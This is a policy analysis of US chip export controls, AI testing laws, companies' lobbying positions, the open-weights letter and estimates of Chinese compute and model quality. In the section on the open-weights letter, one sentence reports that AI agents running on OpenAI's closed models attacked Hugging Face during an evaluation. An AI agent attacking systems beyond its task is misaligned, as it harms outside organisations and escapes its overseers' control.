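Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the Diffusion Rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). On 27 February its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to change the rule. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he objected that it placed friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel in a second tier subject to chip limits. Microsoft could obey the limits, but Smith wrote that customers in those countries had begun to doubt that it could supply the computing power they would need later, and might turn to China.

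Smith (2025) made a fuller case to the Senate Commerce Committee in May. In *Winning the AI race*, he asked the government to remove the quantity caps but keep the security standards for data centres, which make it harder to divert chips to China. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries at the time. Smith compared AI to telecommunications, where Huawei's subsidised equipment had become central to many countries' networks before the US government reacted. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei could make plenty of network equipment to export but has struggled to make enough AI chips for China alone. Smith himself described the chips China was offering developing countries as scarce.

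OpenAI also wanted the second tier to shrink, whereas Anthropic wanted even tighter limits on the countries in it, according to Fortune (2025).

Microsoft was willing to restrict chip sales to China itself. By November 2025 it had publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, Reuters reports. Warren later called the Senate's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act a "re-work" of that bill, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). But the GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority, and Microsoft's support for that does not show that it supports banning some sales outright.

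Microsoft supported strict rules on testing earlier than most. In September 2023 Smith backed a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included "a licensing regime under an independent oversight body", as he explained in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). In July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed Hassabis's plan, which would start with voluntary tests but could end in something close to the licensing Microsoft wanted in 2023.

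### Amazon

There is less evidence on Amazon's position, and some of it is second-hand. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials in Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported the GAIN AI Act. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Amazon did not respond to its questions.

Amazon had a commercial reason to support the bill besides priority for scarce chips, since it would have let "trusted entities" ship chips abroad without a government licence. According to investingLive (2025), this exemption was part of the bill's appeal to Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic because it would make operating abroad easier. The bill would have loosened the rules for some of Nvidia's largest customers while restricting Nvidia's own sales to China.

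At the White House in July 2023, Amazon and six other companies voluntarily promised to have employees and outside experts test their models before release. That promise does not show whether Amazon would support a law requiring the tests.

### Meta

Meta had taken no position on the GAIN AI Act by November 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has discussed competition with China mainly in terms of American companies' need for more electricity, more data centres and fewer obstacles to publishing open-weight models.

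On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It also promised to publish a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg explained the reasoning behind the release the same day in *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that a few companies or governments will control it. He argues that history gives little reason to hope that whoever holds such power will use it kindly, so the safest course is to spread it widely. Publishing the weights does this because people can then run and adapt a model without its developer's permission.

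Zuckerberg argues that the government should work closely with developers and not impose "a rigid process and review timeline" in all cases (Citizen Digital, *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*). He also wants it to remove barriers that hold American open models back against Chinese ones, including limits on distillation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Anthropic, by contrast, wants a law against distillation attacks on its models. The disagreement is about copying a competitor's model without permission. Nobody disputes Meta's right to distill its own models, as it did when it made Glimmer from Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026).

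Zuckerberg's argument is strong when the danger is a government or dominant company abusing AI. It also partly applies to cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons. If a model helps one person make a dangerous virus, having the model too doesn't protect other people, since they would still need vaccines and hospitals, which take far longer to provide.

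In September, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that he trusts developers to test their own models because customers and courts both push them towards safety. He argued that people will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. However, customers' demand for obedient agents does not discourage developers from releasing models that would help a user with an attack. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and that other companies could hire independent evaluators, as Meta does, without waiting for everyone else.

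Meta has also given its independent board power to approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether releases meet them. This is a real internal check, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

Critics think Meta is trying to avoid binding rules. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for "pacing" AI development in September and that Zuckerberg did not. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote in October that Zuckerberg had drafted a voluntary AI pledge that President Trump was promoting, and that it had no penalties or timeline. Khanna opposes the pledge, but his account of its contents is consistent with Zuckerberg's public position.

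Meta has also fought strict state laws. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, warning that the bill would discourage companies from publishing open models. In September 2025 it set up a political group, the American Technology Excellence Project, and committed tens of millions of dollars to help elect state politicians who favour AI development. Like Google and OpenAI, Meta has complained of a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules.

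### xAI

Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it. In August 2024 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He added that he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years.

The bill would probably have applied to Musk's own company, xAI, which was about to switch on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. At peak speed, those chips could reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. xAI would then have had the same duties as OpenAI, although some critics suspected that Musk wanted to slow OpenAI down while xAI caught up.

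Since then xAI has supported safety rules more selectively. In July 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet the EU's legal duty to evaluate their most powerful models. It rejected the other chapters as harmful to innovation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The companies that signed are willing to accept required evaluations in Europe but may not want them in the United States.

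Kahn reports that in July 2026 Musk called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Musk then joined the September calls for pacing. These remarks suggest he still favours some outside control, but they are less specific than his support for SB 1047, a bill with defined duties and penalties. xAI's position on chip exports is unclear.

### What cloud companies stand to gain

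The positions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google seem to reflect their commercial interests as cloud companies. A cloud company can earn money in a foreign market only if it can get chips into the data centres that serve that market, so it has reason to oppose slow licences and caps on exports to friendly countries. It also has reason to dislike rules that delay its foreign customers or make them doubt that their service will continue. But it may gain when the government keeps chips from Chinese buyers, because American customers then wait less for scarce chips and Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba have less computing power to compete with abroad.

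If these interests explain the companies' lobbying, cloud companies should favour strict limits on sales to China and loose limits on their own data centres in other countries. Microsoft fits this pattern, and so does Amazon if the report of its private lobbying is right. Google fits only in part, because it objected to the Diffusion Rule but took no position on the GAIN AI Act. Google designs its own AI chips, so it needs priority access to Nvidia's chips less, but that cannot be the whole explanation because Amazon designs chips too.

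Microsoft's positions do not prove a commercial motive, because a company that sincerely worried about China's military could take the same ones. The licence requirement for remote access in the House's final defence bill is a better test of motive. It would keep computing power from Chinese developers, but cloud companies would bear much of the burden through lost customers and extra checks, so a cloud company that supported it would be putting security ahead of its immediate interest.

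| Developer | Chip controls | Step of testing supported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and remote access (November 2026) | Mandatory testing, with government power to block a model (November 2026); a weaker version in its draft bill (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Strict on China, looser elsewhere (March 2025); reported support for action in Congress (November 2026) | Mandatory testing, with no power to block a release (June 2026) |
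| Google | "Balanced" controls with lighter burdens on cloud companies (March 2025); no position on the GAIN AI Act (November 2025) | Voluntary testing first, then release approval by a standards body, as proposed by Hassabis (July 2026) |
| Microsoft | No caps on friendly countries (May 2025); American buyers ahead of Chinese ones (November 2025) | Release approval through licences (September 2023); Hassabis's plan (July 2026) |
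| Amazon | American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, according to a press report (November 2025) | Voluntary testing (July 2023); view of a US testing law unclear |
| Meta | No position on the GAIN AI Act (November 2025) | Voluntary testing (September 2026) |
| xAI | Unclear | Mandatory testing, through Musk's support for SB 1047 (August 2024); Hassabis's plan as a starting point (July 2026) |

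## The case for selling chips abroad and keeping testing light

Nvidia, many developers of open-weight models, technology investors and several trade groups want the United States to allow American chips to be sold widely abroad and to let developers release most models without asking permission. They agree with Anthropic and OpenAI that America should lead in AI. But they think a country keeps its lead by getting the rest of the world to build on its products, and that withholding American chips or delaying American models therefore helps competitors, often Chinese companies.

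Nvidia is an AI developer as well as a chipmaker, and publishes its own open-weight models under the name Nemotron. It also gains when other developers publish open-weight models, because anyone who runs one needs chips.

### Huang's argument for selling to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China makes Chinese companies dependent on American technology (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). His argument rests on software as much as on chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools the company has built up since the 2000s. A program that relies on CUDA will not run on Huawei's Ascend chips until somebody rewrites and retunes it, and few Chinese engineers will do that while they can buy Nvidia's products. Instead, they learn CUDA, publish code that uses it and report its faults, which makes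 it more useful to everyone else.

A ban would push those engineers towards Huawei. Chinese developers would have to use its chips, even if they were poor at first, and the developers' money and fault reports would help Huawei improve them. Huawei would also have a protected home market in China, where Huang valued the AI market at $50 billion in 2025. He told investors that year that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Once Huawei could make good chips in quantity, it could sell them across Asia and Africa together with Chinese models tuned to run on them, so the United States would face a new competitor in other markets after losing the Chinese one.

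Foreign sales also pay for research. Designing a new generation of chips costs billions of dollars before the first one ships, so each extra market helps fund products that American customers will also use. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made this argument against the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first. *Say no to veto*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, puts the foreign share of leading American chipmakers' revenue at roughly two-thirds.

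Huang concludes that the United States should sell China chips good enough that Chinese developers don't switch from American chips, while keeping better ones for Americans. The H200 fits this description, since Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times its total processing performance. In remarks prepared for House members on 1 December 2026, Huang accepted that national security requires boundaries on chip sales, but wrote that within them "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete".

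Huang was more guarded two days later before the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure" uses American technology, and that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than anyone else. He never directly asked for permission to sell to China in the statement.

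This case deserves attention because it concerns the long-term effects of export controls. The controls work only while China needs American technology, so if they ended that need sooner, they would also stop working sooner. Huawei is still far from meeting that need itself. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, cited an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal only 1% to 2% of America's. Huang is concerned with later years, after a protected market has given Huawei time to gain customers and practice.

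But the two aims of selling within limits conflict, because a chip good enough to stop Chinese developers from switching is also good enough to help them train strong models. Huang's argument holds only if their dependence on American chips is worth more to the United States than the computing power is to China, and he has not shown that this is true of the H200.

Keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips also requires their government's cooperation. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and required import licences for the H200, so it was limiting its companies' reliance on Nvidia even when Washington was willing to sell. If Beijing intends to replace American chips anyway, selling them gives Chinese developers computing power in the meantime without delaying the replacement much.

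The point about research money holds only if Nvidia can make additional chips for China. When American customers are already waiting for everything its suppliers can produce, a sale to China replaces another sale and adds little to the research budget. The two-thirds figure doesn't prove the point, because it covers sales to every foreign country, and nobody is proposing to ban most of those sales.

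### What Nvidia now concedes

Huang used to be certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On 3 December he told senators that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added in his written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone. He still maintains that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if Nvidia's checks were careless, because it concerns only what the company believed.

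Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced changes to its export policies. It said it trusted Congress to decide, with the administration, which chips may go to countries of concern and how many. It named no chip, quantity or bill, so it could accept the principle and still oppose any particular limit. Nvidia also wrote that it had "always supported" giving American and allied customers first access to its best chips, although it had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act's proposal to make this a legal duty.

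In the most concrete change, Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool relies on server data and signal delay, as one method of complying with the Chip Security Act would. In November, it covered just over 100,000 chips, few compared with the millions that American companies sell each year.

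One news report, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), says the tool verifies the identity and location of the chips' users, but Nvidia's announcement mentions only the products. Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide to deal with Chinese developers who use chips remotely. It also supports legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis.

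The halt in H200 shipments is weaker evidence of Huang's own views. Nvidia announced it during the 11 days between his resignation and his return as chief executive, and his Senate statement does not discuss whether shipments should resume. The other concessions came the day before House members questioned him, so they may show what Nvidia will accept under pressure more than they show a change of mind. Huang's explanation was that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" the company's place in geopolitics.

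These admissions weaken one part of his case for sales without refuting the whole case. Selling China only second-best chips preserves an American lead if China cannot get the best ones some other way. Smuggling undermines that limit but leaves China's dependence on American software intact, since smuggled Nvidia chips also run CUDA.

### The objection to tracking chips

Huang's strategy requires foreign buyers to trust American products, and trade groups argue that the Chip Security Act would damage that trust. On 3 September 2026 groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) asked Congress to remove three chip bills from the defence bill. In their letter, quoted by Roll Call, they argued that "merely creating the impression" of growing government control over American technology does harm, and that location checks would reinforce a belief that US products "cannot be trusted".

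If American law requires each chip to report its location, a ministry in Indonesia choosing chips for a national data centre may wonder what else the chips can report and whether Washington could switch them off in a dispute. The manufacturer can deny this, but the ministry has no easy way to check the inside of a chip. It may then prefer a supplier whose government has passed no such law, even if the American mechanism only measures distance.

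In a March 2026 statement that appears in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI accepted that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where their products are. But it objected that a government mandate would push countries that should be core customers towards alternatives.

Other objections are technical. The Semiconductor Industry Association refused to support "blanket mandates" for untested and perhaps infeasible mechanisms, in a statement that DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* reproduces. Some secure data centres have little or no connection to the internet, so their chips could not answer a distant server. Smugglers might learn to fake the replies, and a new feature could contain a flaw that hackers exploit. Trade groups have therefore asked that a government standards body study the technology before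 Congress requires it.

The letter also opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, arguing that they would hurt America's dominance in world markets. It called the first bill's 18-month period "an eternity", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A new generation of chips appears about once a year, so a chip barred from sale in China for 18 months could be out of date before the restriction ends.

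The Chip Security Act's sponsors addressed some of these points in the bill's text. The version filed with the House Rules Committee in 2025 allowed only technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law. The June 2026 text added that the mechanisms must work at scale and follow good practice in privacy and security. These provisions address careless engineering, but they can't remove the suspicion created by Washington imposing the mechanisms.

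Supporters of the bill argue that tracking the location of AI chips would make more sales possible. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) reports their view that American companies could sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. If a government cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers, it has to restrict both. NBC News also reports that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology told Congress the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive, though such companies might win business from it.

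Some supporters would want the bills even if they reduced sales, because they consider keeping computing power from China's military more important than trade. The Foundation for American Innovation and two other conservative groups wrote to House leaders in August that letting adversaries buy or use advanced chips was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Fleet Intelligence now offers a way to test ITI's prediction. Nvidia is requiring a location check for a group of foreign customers and using it to satisfy American officials, which is close to what the trade groups said would frighten buyers away. The prediction looks weak if those customers keep ordering, and stronger if they turn to other suppliers. However, a manufacturer's check may worry foreign governments less than one required by American law.

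ITI told Axios that its members were "aligned" against the bills, but it had said in an earlier letter (ITI, 2025) that it expresses members' collective opinions, not the position of any one company. By November, one member, OpenAI, was reportedly supporting action in Congress.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Palantir, the French developer Mistral, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The government was considering a ban on Chinese AI models at the time. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent safety-based restrictions, which were a reasonable worry after the government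 restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list of signatories. James also wrote that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud. OpenAI signed within about a day, and by 2 August there were 235 signatories, including Amazon. In September Axios described Anthropic as the only major company that had not signed directly, which would mean Google had joined by then.

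The letter's central claim is that American leadership depends on AI spreading through every industry, which no single frontier model can achieve. Hospitals and factories can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it to their work and keep their data private. An open model also spares them from depending on one supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the product. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reports the warning that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems.

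The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Once a model is released, its developer has no control over it, and others can modify it in ways that are hard to trace or undo. But the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models are not automatically safe, because relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

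Events that month gave this last claim some support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, one of the letter's first signatories, ran on OpenAI's closed models during OpenAI's own evaluation. Nvidia made a similar point in reply to Amodei's warning that nobody can recall released weights, telling Axios that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". This is true but doesn't answer Amodei's warning, because a developer can withdraw only a closed model.

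Fortune (2026) reports that Huang compared open models to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code became part of the foundations of the internet despite early doubts. The comparison works well for innovation and competition, but less well for safety. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and send out a correction. Researchers can examine a model's weights too, but these are billions of numbers whose effects they understand only in part. Even if developers release a corrected model, a person who wants the dangerous abilities will keep the old version.

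### Objections to strict testing

The letter is about restrictions on open weights, so its argument applies to a testing law mainly where a failed test could block a release. Investors and developers of open models have raised broader objections to particular bills. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, for example, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

Many supporters of light testing fear that testing laws will favour the largest companies. A set of evaluations costs roughly the same whatever the developer's size, so a $5 million set would take 10% of annual revenue at a company earning $50 million, but 0.01% at one earning $50 billion. Large companies also already have lawyers and security staff, while a start-up would have to hire them before earning anything from its model.

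Legislators try to spare small companies by applying the rules only above a threshold of training compute, but a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies as computing power gets cheaper. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. If computing power halves in price every two years, the same run will cost $35 million four years later. A run at the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's October draft bill would cost only $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

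This is a good reason to update thresholds or combine them with a revenue test, as SB 53 and Anthropic's draft both do, but a weaker reason to have no testing law. A small company can build a dangerous model, and if it is exempt from testing because of its size, the public bears the risk.

Open-weight developers face a separate difficulty because many safety duties assume continuing control over a model, and they can't control other people's copies. No developer can guarantee that every modification someone else makes will be harmless, so the most capable open models might never pass under a strict standard of proof.

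Anthropic concludes from the same fact that these models need harder tests. Supporters of open weights answer that the law should punish the person who misuses a tool, as it usually does with software. Their analogy is persuasive for ordinary fraud, where the police can often catch the offender and a court can compensate the victim, but much less so for a biological weapon, because punishing the attacker would not undo mass deaths.

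Chinese competition gives developers who want light testing their best argument. If a Chinese open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities is already online, blocking an American model's release prevents little harm, because attackers can download the Chinese one, but it denies hospitals and factories an American option. A sensible test would therefore measure how much a new model adds to what people can already get. The argument fails when an American model would be the first to offer a dangerous ability, because publishing it would create the risk.

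Delay matters to closed developers as well. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026. If the lead were six months, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of the time in which American companies can sell something Chinese companies can't, and an understaffed agency could take longer. A foreign bank that chooses a Chinese model during the delay may keep it for years. But unless the law also restricted internal use, as Amodei proposed in November, the review would delay only sales. It need not slow American research, because a developer could keep using the model to build the next one.

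### Forecasts and value judgments

Much of this case consists of forecasts, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

| Forecast | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Selling chips to China keeps its developers on CUDA | The share of new Chinese models trained on Huawei's chips, in periods when Nvidia could sell and when it couldn't |
| A ban makes Huawei a stronger exporter | Huawei's output and foreign orders after controls tighten, allowing for Chinese subsidies |
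| Chinese revenue pays for American research | Whether Nvidia's research spending moves with its sales in China |
| Location checks drive buyers away | Orders from the neoclouds that must use Fleet Intelligence |
| Open weights help defenders more than attackers | How quickly each side uses a new open model to find flaws, and how quickly defenders fix them |
| Release approval moves customers to Chinese models | Market shares in countries where American releases arrive late |

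None of these comparisons would isolate the effect of American policy. Huawei's progress depends on Chinese subsidies and access to foreign machines as well as on Nvidia's absence, and nobody can observe how China would have developed under a different American policy. Still, a company that makes a forecast can say in advance what result would change its mind. Huang has not named a level of Huawei exports, or of Chinese AI ability, that would lead him to favour a ban.

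Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. One person might agree that chip sales prolong America's commercial lead but still refuse to let American chips help train a Chinese weapons system. Another might agree that open weights raise the risk of an attack but accept that risk because they think it would be worse for three companies to control the best AI.

The word "premature" in the open-weights letter reflects a judgment about how much proof of danger is needed before imposing a restriction. People who mainly fear losing useful products and competition will wait for clear evidence of harm, while those who are mainly worried about an irreversible catastrophe will act on less, knowing that some of their restrictions will prove unnecessary.

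## Whether chip controls slow Chinese AI

Chip controls slow Chinese AI only if they leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have and the shortage makes their models worse. Any delay could be temporary if, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicts, the controls help Huawei replace American chips. There is good evidence that China is short of computing power and that Huawei is unlikely to make up the shortage this decade. It is much less certain how far the shortage holds back Chinese models, because they are closer in quality to American ones than you would expect from the difference in chips.

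### How much compute China has

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Researchers use this unit to add up different kinds of chip. They divide each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5.

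| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models and reached almost the same total. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude.

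The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which would give China about 14%. Epoch's own figures for China are lower because they count different things. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records, and estimates that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 went to China, including what China made itself, and 72% went to the United States. Chinese secrecy adds to the uncertainty, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch's data on large computing sites as lower bounds.

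A national total also doesn't show how widely the chips are scattered, and a large training run needs many of them in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How much the controls remove

Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the ban of April 2025 and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Smuggling cases in the same study imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 720,000 H100s, so the controls cut the computing power that Chinese companies got for their money by about 70%. The loss, half a million H100-equivalents, is larger than China's whole stock of legally bought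 foreign chips. This estimate of the loss may be too high, because Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to sell and because the H20 is better at inference than its score suggests.

Smugglers have made up some of the loss. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The study combines two calculations. The first starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted or missing chips reported in court cases and press investigations, subtracts some for false allegations and failed shipments, and scales up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each seems to sell.

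The first calculation depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. Two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and the alleged diversion through Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power in its list, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

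Renting is probably a larger source of compute than smuggling, and until recently it was mostly legal. Cloud companies do not publish how much China rents, so estimates vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Chinese developers can probably use rented chips for large training runs, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are practical, arguing that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same site.

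On 16 November 2026 the US government acted against both the smuggling and the renting of chips. It began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). By ChinaTalk's figures, these two routes supply slightly more than half of China's compute. How well officials enforce the new rules could therefore matter more than which chips Nvidia is allowed to sell to China directly.

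The small recorded sales of the H200 are a poor measure of what Chinese developers want, because every delivery also needed Beijing's permission. Those sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the company has said that its licences drew little interest, Roll Call reports. An opponent of controls could conclude that the restrictions have already driven Chinese buyers to Huawei, and a supporter that Chinese companies will not come to depend on American chips even when they may buy them, but the sales figures are not good evidence for either conclusion. Chinese companies had asked for 3.4 million American chips. If most of those were as fast as an H200, the order was larger than all the compute China now has.

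### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6% across the estimate's range.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory. Of this year's 1.5 million Ascends, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

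Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is another limit. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In a simple model,

share of working chips = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei shrank its processors from roughly 665 square millimetres in its 2025 products to roughly 400 in its 2026 products, and Epoch thinks it did so mainly to improve yield. If a factory leaves 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 14% of chips of the larger size would work, compared with 30% of the smaller ones. TSMC reportedly made many of the older processors, but Huawei now relies much more on SMIC, whose best process fits only half as many transistors into the same area as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new chips.

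With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times that much memory would raise the share to 11%. These figures exaggerate Huawei's weakness at inference, where memory bandwidth matters more. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three of Huawei's newest chips when answering users, and eight to ten when training a frontier model. But Huawei's 2028 output would be only about 3% of Nvidia's even when measured by memory bandwidth.

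Some of what Huang predicted about the controls' effect on Huawei over time is happening. The research firm Bernstein projects that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's reaches about half, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Cunningham finds technically plausible. As recently as 2025, only two notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

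But the controls both help and hurt Huawei. The ban on Nvidia's chips helps it in the ways Huang describes, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, more demand will do little to raise its output for now. Huang may therefore be right that the controls improve Huawei's software and finances, but wrong to expect large exports this decade. That conclusion depends on the equipment controls holding, so people who want to restrict chips have a reason to care about the MATCH Act. Beijing has also helped protect Huawei's market by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips.

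### How far behind Chinese models are

The best public measurements come from CAISI, the US government's testing body. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then looks for the date when the best American model had the same ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. The scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

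On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. The gap was largest on tests whose questions developers could not have seen. On a hidden test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. Public tests can understate a gap because their questions leak into training data, and because there is little room to tell two models apart once both score above 90%.

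CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap two months later. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cyberattack skills it matched a model from February, a lag of four months.

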